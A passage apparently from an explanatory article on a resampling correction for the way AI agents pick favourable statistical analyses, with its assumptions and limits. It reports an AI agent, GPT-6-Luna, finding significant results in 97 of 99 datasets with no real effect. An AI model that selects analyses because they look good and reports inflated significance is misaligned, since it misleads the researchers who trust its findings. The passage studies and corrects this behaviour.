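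If there is no effect, a favourable subset should turn up about 1.23% of the time, so the overall chance of choosing this analysis is 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% ≈ 6.5%. The agents were 15.8/6.5 ≈ 2.4 times as likely to choose it when it looked good as they were overall. Multiplying the p-value by that factor raises it from 0.012 to 0.030. The result is still significant, but weaker than the agent reported.

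In their simulations without any real effects, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 datasets, while a test based on this correction rejected the null hypothesis in about 5%. The method assumes that agents choose analyses in much the same way on a subset as on the full data, and that they describe those analyses accurately. The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough to be counted, which is difficult when the request is very open-ended.

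The correction covers only the agent's own search under one fixed prompt, so it can't account for a researcher who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results. It also doesn't work for human analysts, who can't repeat an analysis on a thousand subsets with no memory of the earlier runs. Readers can still compare a published result with other analyses of the same data, provided they treat a small m-value as a reason to find out which choices made the result unusual.
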